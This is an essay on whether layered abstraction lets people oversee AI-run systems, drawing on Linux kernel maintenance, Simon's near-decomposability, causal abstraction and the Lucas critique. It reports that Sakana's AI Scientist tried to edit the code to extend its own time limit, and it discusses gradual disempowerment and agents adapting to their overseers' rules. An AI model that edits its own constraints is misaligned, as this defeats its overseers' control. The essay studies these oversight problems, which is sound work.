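# Hierarchical abstraction as a way for humans to comprehend far more complex systems

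## The argument from layered oversight, and what it means to comprehend a system

Hierarchical abstraction is a way of handling a system too large for anyone to hold in mind. People divide the system into parts and describe each part briefly. Then they group the parts, describe the groups, and continue until the top description is short enough to work with. Large companies and computer programs depend on this method, and the people in charge of them act on descriptions that leave out nearly all the detail.

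AI systems do a growing share of the work in firms, codebases, markets and public institutions. Any of these is an AI-run system if AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions. Researchers disagree about whether layered description would let people understand and oversee such systems. Some expect it to become the main way people deal with AI, while others expect AI-run economies to outgrow human understanding altogether.

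### How people oversee the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones. Version 7.2 has more than 43 million lines of code, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in a slightly earlier release. Only Linus Torvalds can merge changes into the official version, and he does not read them all. In one older release, he directly chose 112 of more than 9,500 changes, according to the Linux Kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. The rest reached him through maintainers, developers who are each responsible for one portion of the code.

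Dave Airlie is one of them. He maintains the kernel's graphics code, which runs to between one and two million lines, and described the job in Software Engineering Radio's *Dave Airlie on Linux Kernel Maintenance* (2026). More than 300 people contribute to that code in each release, though Airlie would have said a hundred before he counted. He deals regularly with 15 to 20 of them. Six or seven maintainers send their work to Airlie and a co-maintainer, other people send work to those maintainers, and the developers who write most of the code are below them. Every week Airlie gathers what the maintainers under him have accepted, checks that it compiles, and sends it to Torvalds. He reviews very little of it himself because he trusts the maintainers below him to have done so, and they trust the people below them.

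An *abstraction* is a description of a system that leaves out detail to be usable for some purpose. Airlie's weekly list of fixes is one. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, for whom the purpose of abstraction was "not to be vague, but to create a new semantic level" on which one can be exact. The paper's own definition is broader and covers any scheme of entities and relations, detailed or not. It distinguishes the scheme from its representation, the form in which a person sees it. This distinction matters for oversight because a clearer chart of Airlie's list would improve the representation without adding anything to what the list covers. A description can also have too little or too much detail for its user. Torvalds would learn too little from a note reading "graphics fixes", and he would be overwhelmed by the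 full text of the two or three thousand changes that Airlie handles in a release cycle.

A *level*, or layer, is one description in a stack of descriptions, and each of its units summarises a group of units in the level below. At a low level of the kernel, the units are single changes. Higher up, they are collections, such as the code for Intel's graphics chips, and higher still, "graphics" is a single unit beside networking and memory management. A *hierarchy* is a system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems. It doesn't need a chain of command. The kernel's code is a hierarchy without one, although the maintainers have something like one.

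*Span* is the number of units directly below one unit. It is six or seven for Airlie and his co-maintainer, and closer to 30 for Torvalds, judging by the number of top maintainers he invites to a yearly summit. An *interface* is what one part of a system exposes for other parts to rely on. A graphics developer can call a memory function by its name, with its inputs in the agreed order, without learning how it works. If someone changes the agreed form of a core function, every pending change that uses the old form conflicts with the new one.

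### The argument in four premises

Torvalds answers for tens of millions of lines that he has mostly not read, and the kernel works. A hopeful argument about AI generalises from cases like his:

1. Layers let a limited mind reach into a large system.
2. In many systems, people can safely ignore the detail that the layers hide.
3. People already oversee firms, economies and codebases this way.
4. AI-run systems would keep the features that make it work.

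Therefore people could understand AI-run systems well enough to oversee them.

The least controversial step in the argument is that layers extend a person's reach. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) treats this as a search problem. Finding one item among N in a flat list can take N looks, while finding it in nested groups of C takes roughly C × log<sub>C</sub> N. With groups of ten, a person could find any one of 43 million lines in about eight steps and 80 looks.

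The saving is real only if each group's description reliably describes its contents. People can ignore hidden detail fairly safely when a system is near-decomposable, meaning its parts interact much more strongly within groups than between them. Otherwise they face leaks, where hidden detail affects the level above and the abstraction alone is misleading.

The Linux kernel supports the claim that people already oversee systems this way, if "oversee" means noticing and correcting failures rather than preventing all of them. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most releases go out with a handful of known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do.

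The most doubtful assumption is that AI-run systems would keep the features that make layered oversight work. In the Linux kernel, several of those features depend on people. Airlie and Torvalds have worked together for 20 years, and Torvalds trusts a maintainer until he has a reason not to. Reviews take place on public mailing lists, so anyone can go back to them. A release takes nine or ten weeks, and after the first two Torvalds is supposed to accept only fixes. Many users then run the release and report problems. AI has played a small part so far. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), citing a count by the news site LWN, reported that roughly 5% of the changes in version 7.2 carried a tag disclosing AI assistance. Linux is therefore good evidence about layers that have people at every level, but much weaker evidence about layers of machines.

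### Four abilities that "comprehend" can mean

The conclusion also turns on what it is to understand a system "well enough". People use "comprehend" for at least four abilities:

- explaining how the system produces its results;
- predicting what it will do;
- foreseeing the effect of an intervention;
- noticing that one's description of the system has failed.

Foreseeing the effect of an intervention requires more than being able to predict how a system behaves when left alone, because some regularities hold only while no one intervenes. For example, fewer fixes enter the Linux kernel as a release becomes stable, so a week with few fixes is a good sign, but Torvalds could not make the kernel stable by rejecting fixes.

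A routine graphics failure shows how a person can have some of these abilities without the others. When a new kernel leaves some laptop screens dark, the owners notice at once but can't explain why. The standard rule is for maintainers to remove the offending change first and work out what was wrong with it afterward. A maintainer who follows this rule can predict that the screens will come back on before anyone can explain the fault. Airlie can similarly expect trouble from late changes he hasn't read. He stops collecting new work about two weeks before each merge period because experience has taught him that accepting changes freely after that date produces poor results.

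Torvalds has described getting by with even less. In an older interview, TechRadar's *Why Linus Torvalds would rather code than make money*, he said he no longer cared deeply about the networking code because he trusted its maintainer. He looked over incoming changes only to get a general picture, so that when a bug report arrived two weeks later, he would remember that something had changed in that area. That is enough to know where to look for a fault once someone has reported it.

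This kind of oversight depends heavily on users reporting problems. By Torvalds's standard, as Airlie relays it, a regression does not count as one until somebody notices it. That rule does little harm with laptop screens, because users notice when a screen goes dark, but it would be a bad rule for a slow error in a system whose immediate users are other machines. An overseer can often manage without a full explanation, as Torvalds and Airlie do, but one who cannot tell when a description has failed will keep predicting and intervening based on a false picture.

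Being in charge of a system is different from understanding it. Torvalds had the same authority over the thousands of changes he did not choose as over the 112 he did. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn against confusing the two in the case of AI agents, programs that turn a user's goal into a plan and carry it out. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Builders often concentrate on intervention and give users pause buttons and approval prompts. A pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Such users may stay formally accountable for decisions while no longer knowing how the system reached them.

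One of their examples concerns the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built to automate research. Its developers could limit how long an experiment ran. When some experiments went over the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers had full authority to set the limit, but they could not know from setting it whether it would hold. A better track record does not solve this problem. Passi and Singh think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and miss the rare failure.

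### Two expectations about AI-run systems

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces the human labour and thought on which those systems rely. In the more extreme of their two economic scenarios, "the complexity of AI-driven economic systems might exceed human comprehension", and people could then neither make informed economic decisions nor regulate effectively. They compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". They also doubt that closely supervising AI labour would preserve human influence, since the work would probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

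This is a warning about what might happen. Nobody can explain the whole of today's economy either, so the warning describes a loss only if it concerns an ability that people now have at least in part. The mention of regulation suggests that this is the ability to foresee what an intervention will do, which a regulator needs.

Size alone is not a convincing reason to expect that loss. The kernel is already too large to supervise closely, and its maintainers manage anyway. Speed is a more serious problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that financial markets might move too quickly for people to take part, and that firms that keep strict human oversight would likely fall behind firms that do not. Adding layers reduces how much each person must read, but people at every level still need time to read. Moreover, the cattle in the comparison lack influence as well as comprehension, and a better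 description of the farm would not give them influence.

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about the tools people will have. Symbolic methods use explicit rules, categories and specifications, which a person can read and dispute. Sun's running example is a traffic light, which reduces a crowded intersection to red, yellow or green because a driver cannot track everything in it. Self-driving vehicles that exchange data and predict one another's paths might not need the light, but pedestrians, traffic engineers and city regulators still would, since they cannot inspect what goes on inside the vehicles. Sun concludes that people will increasingly understand, supervise, verify and regulate AI through symbolic abstractions, even where the AI does not compute with them.

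Sun points out that human memory and attention have changed little while machines have improved, which is a good reason to think people will need such abstractions. But this does not show that the abstractions will be good enough. In Sun's own theory, an abstraction that merges two different situations loses the distinction between them, so even flawless reasoning from it can lead to conclusions that do not hold in reality.

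In the kernel, unlike at the intersection, the description cannot easily diverge from the code, because Airlie's weekly request points to the very code that Torvalds then merges. The vehicles at the intersection steer by their own models, so the light would guide a pedestrian safely only while something made them obey it. Sun could therefore be right, and so could Kulveit and colleagues, if people kept a readable interface to AI-run systems but the systems stopped matching it.

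Some AI work is already too large for anyone to follow directly. In September 2026 OpenAI put roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents worked for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they sent 2.7 million messages and arrived at a solution. Reading those messages at ten seconds each, day and night, would take a person about ten months.

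The work did have layers of a kind. Separate groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to consolidate each group's most useful insights for later prompts. But people can rely on the result without trusting those summaries or reading the messages. A version of the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a mathematician can start from the statement of the theorem to learn what the agents established. Nobody has a comparable statement of what a firm or a market should achieve, or a program that could certify that it had done so.

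## How layers let a limited mind reach into a large system

A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, and layered description works within this limit by showing only a few at a time. In the search model from *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, the group size C is the number of concepts a person can keep in mind at once. Nesting N concepts in groups of that size takes at least log<sub>C</sub> N levels, so a search takes about C × log<sub>C</sub> N looks. The paper presents this as theory and reports no experiment, though other researchers have timed people searching through layers.

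### Levels are cheap and summaries are not

For a system of a million items, a person who can consider ten things at a time needs six levels of summaries, with each summary covering ten things from the level below. The lowest level has 100,000 summaries, the next has 10,000, and so on up to one at the top. Someone who starts at the top and chooses among ten options at each level sees 60 options on the way down to a single item. A system a thousand times larger needs only three more levels.

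| Items at the bottom | Levels | Things seen on one path | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 111 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 60 | 111,111 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 90 | 111,111,111 |

The number of summaries, shown in the last column, grows as fast as the system does. It equals (N − 1) ÷ (C − 1), or about one summary for every nine items when the span is ten. At ten seconds per item, reading one path takes ten minutes in the million-item system and fifteen in the billion-item system. If each summary takes ten minutes to write, one person working full time would need a little over nine years to write them all for the smaller system and more than 9,000 years for the larger one.

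A wider span means fewer summaries to write but more to read on the way to any one item. With a span of 100, a million items need only 10,101 summaries, but a reader following a path down to one item sees 300 things, compared with 60 for a span of 10.

The overseer can't write all this, because they would first have to read the whole system, which layers are supposed to make unnecessary. In the Linux kernel, the maintainers below Airlie do much of this work. The model of search leaves this work out because it starts from an existing hierarchy.

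The labour can still be worthwhile. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers who make watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, so an interruption undoes only the group he is working on. Each watch takes Hora 111 assemblies, the same number as in the first row of the table. But with a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a large system group by group and records each result loses only one group's work when interrupted.

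### Summaries take time to reach the top

Layers also add delay, because each level has to wait for the one below. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Radner modelled a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judged the firm's efficiency by how many managers it used and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it. Sharing the work among more managers shortens the delay but costs more, and some delay always remains.

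Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, worked out what this means for a firm that is trying to track something that drifts at random, such as demand for its product. The firm collects n reports, each with some error, and needs d days to combine them. If it takes a new sample every day, the average squared error of its estimate is

s ÷ n + d × v

where s is the variance of the error in a single report and v is the variance that the drift adds each day. More reports shrink the left-hand term, but they take longer to combine, which enlarges the right-hand one.

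Suppose s is 100, v is 1, and combining reports in groups of ten takes one day per level. Ten reports then give an error of 11, and a hundred give 3. A thousand give 3.1, because the extra day of delay adds more error than the extra reports remove. If the drift is ten times as fast, the errors are 20, 21 and 30.1, and the firm does best with ten reports and a single level.

Meagher and colleagues found the same pattern in their models. When managers cost nothing, the best administrative staff size grows as the environment becomes more stable. When managers cost money, a small staff is best in a very stable environment too, because a few reports are enough to keep up with it.

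Layers help less when a system changes quickly. If each summary covers ten items, a billion-item system has only three more levels than a million-item one, but the top summary will be out of date if the system changes faster than summaries can pass up through all nine levels. AI systems could write summaries much faster and more cheaply than managers do, though the overseer would then depend on how reliable those summaries were.

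### How people do on a real path

The search model assumes that people choose the right group every time. Simon shows how much depends on this with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. The difference comes entirely from learning at every step whether the last choice was right. In a hierarchy of summaries, readers have to get this feedback from the labels.

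Researchers have measured how people search menus and websites with good and poor labels. *Modeling Information Navigation* (Miller and Remington, 2004) describes D. Miller's 1981 menu experiment, in which people looked for one item among 64 and chose wrongly less than 1% of the time. They were fastest with two levels of eight choices, at just under three seconds. The formula C × log<sub>C</sub> N gets this slightly wrong because it counts only the looking, and people also need time at each new level to make a selection and take in the next menu. It gives 16 looks for two levels of eight but only 12 for three levels of four or six levels of two, and in general its results are lowest for spans of about three. Menu studies consistently find that about eight choices per page works best when the choices are in no particular order.

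The formula can be badly wrong when labels are poor. Larson and Czerwinski (1998), in *Web Page Design*, compared layouts of a website with 512 pages at the bottom level. By the formula, three levels of eight links should need half as much looking as 16 links followed by 32. Miller and Remington report that people took an average of 58 seconds with three levels, 36 seconds with 16 links followed by 32, and 46 seconds with 32 followed by 16. People often had to go back and try again.

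Miller and Remington suspected that the labels were the cause and tested this with 45 students, who looked for items on a site organised like a department store. One version had three levels, with about six links per page on the first two and about thirteen on the third. Another left out the top level and started with 37 links. The students found a birdbath, which the researchers had judged clearly labelled, in 10 seconds with three levels and 45 with two. A tripod grill, which could have been in several places, took them 148 seconds with three levels and 92 with two. Times for two other items chosen for the same comparison did not differ significantly.

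The pattern was clearer when the researchers sorted the tasks by how many clicks each student had needed. The easiest searches took 12 seconds with three levels and 17 with two, while the hardest took 147 seconds with three levels and 99 with two. Sorting by clicks is a little circular, since clicks take time, but the result agrees with the birdbath and grill examples.

They explain that one wrong turn leads to more. Someone who picks the wrong link at the top and then a plausible one in the middle has to back out, recheck the middle page and return to the top, and may by then have forgotten how promising the other links looked. In their computer simulation, the three-level site did worse when the upper labels were vague and the bottom ones exact. When the labels were equally vague on every level, it again did better. The first case is common in oversight, because the bottom level is often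 exact (a line of code, a signed contract) while what people have written above it is vague. An extra level then puts another vague label between the overseer and something clear.

### What a single path leaves out

If the layers are well labeled, an overseer can follow them from the top down to a single item and check it. When laptop screens go dark, for example, someone can go from "graphics" to the code for one maker's chips and then to a single change, checking each summary against what it summarizes. An auditor works in the other direction by picking a payment at random and tracing it up through the accounts.

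An overseer who follows one path learns very little about how distant items affect each other. A million items form about 500 billion pairs, and the last group on a path, with its ten items, contains only 45 of them. The overseer can compare two distant items by following two paths, which takes about 120 looks, but must already know which two to compare, and the hierarchy doesn't help identify them.

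Simon noticed the same gap in ordinary outlines. An outline shows how the main parts relate to one another and how the details within each part relate, but it tends to lose the relations between details in different parts. This loss matters less when those details interact weakly, as in Simon's example of a building whose well-insulated rooms hardly warm or cool one another.

### Short descriptions need repetition

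Finding something is also easier than describing it. A telephone directory is a hierarchy that lets anyone find one number among a million in a few steps, but nobody can write a short description of the numbers themselves. Knowing that a page runs from Baker to Barnes helps a reader find Mr Barlow's number, but not predict what it is.

Simon's explanation is that a short and complete description is possible only where there is redundancy, meaning that some parts of a system can be worked out from others. He illustrates it with a square of 64 letters, eight by eight. The square looks like a jumble, but it contains only four different two-by-two blocks, each of which appears four times. Naming the blocks, and then naming the larger blocks that they form, gives this description:

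| Name | Upper row | Lower row |
|---|---|---|
| s (the whole square) | w x | x w |
| w | a m | m a |
| x | r h | h r |
| a | A B | C D |
| m | M N | O P |
| r | R S | T U |
| h | H I | J K |

Each line uses five symbols, so the seven lines take 35 symbols instead of 64, and a reader can rebuild the entire square from them. The description is shorter because the square repeats some of its blocks. A structure without any redundancy can't be described more briefly than by writing it out in full. If the sixteen small blocks had all been different, the same method would have needed 21 lines and 105 symbols, more than the square itself contains.

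Many real systems repeat themselves. Simon points out that proteins differ enormously but are all arrangements of the same twenty amino acids. Sometimes the repetition is hard to see until someone finds the rule behind it, as with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, where each number is two more than the last.

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured how much layers of definitions shorten mathematics. They analysed MathLib, a library of some 460,000 definitions and theorems written in Lean, and compared each entry's length as written with its length after replacing every term by its definition, repeatedly, until only basic symbols remained. The typical entry was about 50 to 120 words and symbols long at every depth, up to around 300 layers of definitions, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest expansion would run to about 10<sup>104</sup>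 basic symbols, and an entry written in only seven words and symbols expands to 10<sup>48</sup>.

Aksenov and colleagues also proved theorems about when a small stock of names can greatly shorten expressions. If only the quantity of each symbol matters, a few names are enough, as when someone writes a million as seven digits instead of a million strokes. If the symbols can come in any order and the order matters, even a much larger stock of names shortens the hardest sequences only by a constant factor. MathLib behaves like the first case, although order matters in formal proofs. The researchers conclude that the mathematics people care about is a small and unusually compressible part of all possible mathematics.

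MathLib therefore shows that 300 layers can remain readable one page at a time. It is weaker evidence about firms or AI-run systems. A computer can always expand a Lean definition exactly, but nobody can reconstruct a firm's quarter from a summary of it. Mathematicians also chose what to put in the library, so it contains what people were able to handle. Simon raised a similar worry about hierarchies in general, asking whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical or whether it looks hierarchical because they fail to notice the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

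There is some reason to expect AI systems to keep to compressible mathematics too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even agents a billion times faster than people could not handle proofs of 10<sup>100</sup> steps, and so will need nested definitions as much as people do. That seems right for proofs of that length, but such an agent could still work comfortably through a proof a million times too long for any person, without shortening it. If machines compress only as much as they need to for their own use, they could leave a great deal that people cannot follow.

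### Leaving out what is irrelevant

When a system has too little repetition, the only way to shorten its description is to leave something out, and whether that helps depends on what is left out. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested this on people in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* and measured understanding separately from effort.

They began by defining irrelevant detail. Given a set of logical rules and a list of cases, a detail is irrelevant if the rules still give matching answers without it in every case on the list. In a simplified version of one of their tasks, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it lives in water or in mud. If every flower on the list has spiky leaves, the explanation can omit the spikes because they don't affect the answers. It can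 also merge water and mud into "water or mud", since both lead to the same answer. The researchers call the first step removal and the second clustering.

Participants recruited online classified flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of organism, they saw two examples, each with an explanation of why it belonged to a category, and then classified six new specimens without help. One group received full explanations, another clustered explanations, a third explanations with details removed, and a fourth explanations with both changes. The study measured understanding by accuracy on the new specimens and effort by answer time. Participants also rated their confidence.

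People were more accurate with clustered explanations than with full ones, whether or not clustering was combined with removal. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. The group with both changes answered faster than the groups with full or only clustered explanations, so Saribatur and colleagues conclude that the savings in effort come from removal. The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence or in how useful they rated the explanations. People given a better explanation did not seem to notice that it was better, so an overseer's opinion of a summary may be a poor guide to its quality.

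The study is small and its groups are uneven. The paper gives a sample of 99, but the groups add up to 97, with 44 people in the combined group and only 15 in the group with removal alone. The overall effect on accuracy barely reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049). The explanations were also only a few lines long, with one layer of simplification rather than six or nine layers of summaries.

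The result shows that cutting detail can save an overseer time without improving understanding, so a manager who asks only for shorter reports may finish reading sooner but understand no more. Grouping details that work in the same way can improve understanding, even when it saves no time.

A more serious limit is that the definition of irrelevance holds only for the cases on the list. The researchers based that list on the specimens in the experiment, so nobody met an exception. Outside the experiment, someone who had learned the shortened rule might find a smooth-leaved flower that needs water and has a large head. They would call it scented, though under the full rule it is not, and they couldn't tell from the shortened rule that leaves mattered.

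## When detail can safely be ignored

The shortened flower rule was safe only for flowers like those on the researchers' list. Nobody can list every case that could arise in a firm or a codebase, so an overseer needs some other reason to believe that the skipped detail won't matter. The best-developed reason is based on how strongly the parts of a system affect each other.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems that almost fall apart into independent groups. They showed that such a system behaves like two simpler ones laid on top of each other: a set of groups with no links between them, and a small system with one variable per group. A year later Simon put the result as two propositions about near-decomposable systems:

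- In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each group depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

If both hold, someone outside a group needs only a total or an average for it and can ignore everything else inside.

### Two rooms and four thermometers

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Inside, good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. A small numerical version illustrates his propositions.

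Take two rooms side by side, with two cubicles each. The cubicles in the cold room start at 10 and 30 degrees, and those in the warm room at 50 and 70. Only the 30-degree and 50-degree cubicles touch the dividing wall. Within a room, each degree of difference between the cubicles warms the cooler one by 1 degree an hour and cools the warmer one by the same amount. The wall passes heat at a rate w. If a, b, c and d are the four temperatures in order, they change each hour at these rates:

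- a: b − a
- b: (a − b) + w(c − b)
- c: (d − c) + w(b − c)
- d: c − d

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| After two hours, w = 0.01 | 20.07 | 20.62 | 59.38 | 59.93 |
| After two hours, w = 1 | 30.97 | 36.26 | 43.74 | 49.03 |

With the good wall (w = 0.01), each room has settled close to its own starting average of 20 or 60 degrees. If the wall had been perfect, the temperatures in the cold room would have been 19.82 and 20.18 degrees, so ignoring the warm room causes an error of less than half a degree.

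One thermometer per room is now enough. The room averages are 39.3 degrees apart, which implies that the wall is warming the cubicle beside it by 0.393 degrees an hour, close to the true figure of 0.388. Seventy hours later, the forecast difference between the rooms is 19.5 degrees using the two averages and 19.6 using all four temperatures. The averages would have been a poor guide at the start, when the rooms were 40 degrees apart on average but the cubicles at the wall were only 20 apart. The temperatures within each room then settled for two hours, which removed that error.

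With the poor wall (w = 1), the averages give the wrong flow. After two hours they are 12.8 degrees apart, which implies a flow of 12.8 degrees an hour, but the actual flow is 7.5. Heat crosses this wall as easily as it spreads within a room, so the temperature within each room never evens out, and the flow calculated from the averages stays about 70% too high. Calculating from the two-hour averages gives a gap of 4.7 degrees between the rooms an hour later, but the real gap is 7.1.

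The good wall also separates fast changes from slow ones. The temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 70 hours to halve. This makes delay less of a problem in tall hierarchies, because although summaries reach the top slowly, the things they describe also change slowly in a near-decomposable system. Simon thought organisations follow the same pattern, with higher-ranking executives planning further ahead.

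### How weak the links have to be

Ando and Simon's result holds in the limit, as the links between groups shrink towards zero, but real links have some definite strength. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) worked out how accurate the approximation is for such links. Its accuracy depends partly on how tightly each group holds together and partly on the maximum coupling between groups. The dependence on the maximum is a problem for an overseer, because two departments may have hundreds of weak links and one strong one, and a check of a few links at random would probably miss the strong one.

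Of all the systems one could imagine, Simon wrote, "vanishingly few" are near-decomposable, and the closer the approximation has to be, the fewer qualify. He nevertheless thought them common in nature and society. For example, the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices and quantities of a few others, plus some broad totals such as the general price level. Consumption was a large exception because it has strong links to most other parts of the economy, and he had to loosen the idea of near-decomposability to include it.

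Simon compared the boundaries between an organisation's departments to the walls in the heat example. Most people deal regularly with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues, which he attributed to the human limit of one conversation at a time. AI agents may have a much looser limit, or none. A firm that replaced its staff with agents could keep the same departments on its chart while the agents exchanged far more information between departments than people did. The departments would then be less separate than they appeared on the chart, though nobody had decided to make them so.

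### Why so many systems come in parts

Simon used the two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why hierarchies are so common. He argued that complex organisms, like Hora's watches, appear much sooner if their simpler components are stable by themselves, because an accident then destroys only the latest step. He concluded that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." He suggested, half seriously, that the same applies to empires. Alexander built his from Macedonia, Persia and other large existing states, and after his death it broke into some of those same pieces.

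The argument depends heavily on how often the watchmakers are interrupted. If the chance of an interruption were one in ten thousand per part instead of one in a hundred, Tempus would need to add about 1,050 parts per finished watch, including those he had to redo. Hora would need to add about 1,110, because joining his groups takes extra steps, so Tempus would be the more efficient watchmaker. A builder that rarely loses unfinished work therefore has less reason to work in stable groups, and this might apply to an AI system that keeps a perfect record of what it has done so far.

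Stable groups can still interact strongly once they are together. Hora's watch is a hierarchy, but a jammed wheel in one group stops the hands immediately. The watchmaker parable explains why systems have parts, but it does not show that a person can ignore what goes on inside them.

Simon suggested that people may overlook systems that are not hierarchical, because analysing one would mean tracking more interactions than anyone can remember or compute. This weakens the evidence that people can safely ignore detail in many systems, since the familiar examples are not a fair sample. They are either systems built so that people could work on them, like the Linux kernel, or systems that scientists have managed to explain. An AI-run system could come into use simply because it performs well, without anyone having understood it first.

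Someone who suspects that a wall is thin can still test this by heating one cubicle and watching the thermometers in the next room. Changing the system in this way is a stricter test of a description than checking it against past readings.

### Descriptions that survive an intervention

A faithful description is a high-level description that still predicts correctly after someone intervenes in the system. Computer scientists and philosophers have made this exact under the name *causal abstraction*. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain it by comparing two routes from a change in the detailed system to a high-level result. One can make the change, let the system run and summarise what happens. Or one can translate the change into the terms of the summary and work out the result there. The description is faithful if both routes lead to the same place:

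summary of (system after change i) = high-level model after (translation of i)

This must hold for every change that someone might want to make.

In one example, a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements in an election with 99 voters. The detailed model has a variable for each voter, while the high-level model records only the number of yes votes from each of three groups of 33 and who won. Everyone in a group has the same chance of voting yes after seeing a given set of advertisements, so the high-level model gives the right probabilities whichever advertisements the campaign runs. But if someone could bribe a single voter, it isn't clear what the matching change to the group total would be. An overseer therefore has to know which interventions a summary was meant for.

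Beckers and Halpern also warn against adding up variables when different values with the same total lead to different outcomes. Suppose that after two hours someone raises the cold room's average by 2 degrees by warming either one of its cubicles by 4 degrees. With the poor wall, warming the cubicle beside it cuts the flow from 7.5 to 3.5 at once, while warming the far cubicle leaves the flow at 7.5 at first. Raising the average by 2 degrees therefore has no single effect, so the averages are not a faithful description. With the good wall, the choice of cubicle hardly matters, because two hours later it changes the temperature of any cubicle by less than a tenth of a degree.

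The averages in the poorly insulated building could still look trustworthy. Someone who recorded only those averages would soon notice that the gap between the rooms shrinks by about 44% every hour, and forecasts based on that rule would be accurate until somebody turned on a heater.

### Lucas and the models that stopped working

Economists met this problem in the models governments used to choose policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the large statistical models of the economy were good at short-term forecasting and would get better. He argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy, and that simulating policies with them gave "no useful information" about the actual consequences. The numbers in such a model summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. When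 policy changes, those decisions change and the old numbers no longer apply.

One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to fall and output to rise when inflation is high. Many economists read it as a menu from which a government could choose. Lucas described an economy in which the pattern is real and the menu is not. Each seller sees the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. When their price rises more than they expected, they cannot tell whether their goods have become more valuable or all prices have gone up. They assume a bit of both and produce more. For the economy as a whole,

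output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

where k measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise.

Suppose each point of inflation above what sellers expect raises output by half a point, and sellers expect 2% inflation. In years with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and in years with none it is 1% below. A statistician who never observes expectations builds a model in which each extra point of inflation adds half a point of output. The government then raises inflation to 6% for good, and the model predicts output 2% above trend. But once sellers expect 6%, output returns to trend. Raising inflation in the model therefore gives a different result from raising it in the economy, even though the model fit all the earlier data.

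Even k would not stay fixed. In Lucas's model, it falls as the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers learn to attribute price rises to inflation.

Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated how much a tax credit for new equipment raises investment, assuming that firms would treat each change in the credit as permanent. But governments often want firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they invest before it ends. Lucas estimated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce that figure somewhat, but still thought the true effect might be several times larger than their estimates.

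Keynesian economists disputed how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s this argument could explain, but its logic does not depend on that decade. It also allows for better models, which would represent the decisions that produce the statistical pattern. Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of stable, well-understood tax rules, because they could then work out what firms would expect. He saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of the effects of one-off policies.

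AI-run systems seem especially exposed to this kind of failure if the agents in them adjust to their overseers' rules, because software can revise a plan much faster than a firm can revise a budget. In one small example, Sakana's AI Scientist tried to edit its time limit. The run times of its earlier experiments would not have predicted this attempt.

### When the test is too easy to pass

Comparing the two routes requires a mapping between the levels. In a firm, the mapping includes the accounting rules that turn thousands of payments into a profit figure, and the chain of instructions that turns a target into work. If people may choose any mapping, however complicated, a description can pass the test even if they learn little about the system from it.

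Researchers noticed this problem while studying neural networks, the systems behind modern AI. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying these networks to studying the weather or an economy, because all three have huge numbers of small, densely connected variables. Researchers can apply the causal test directly to check whether a network follows some simple procedure, since they can read and change every number inside the network.

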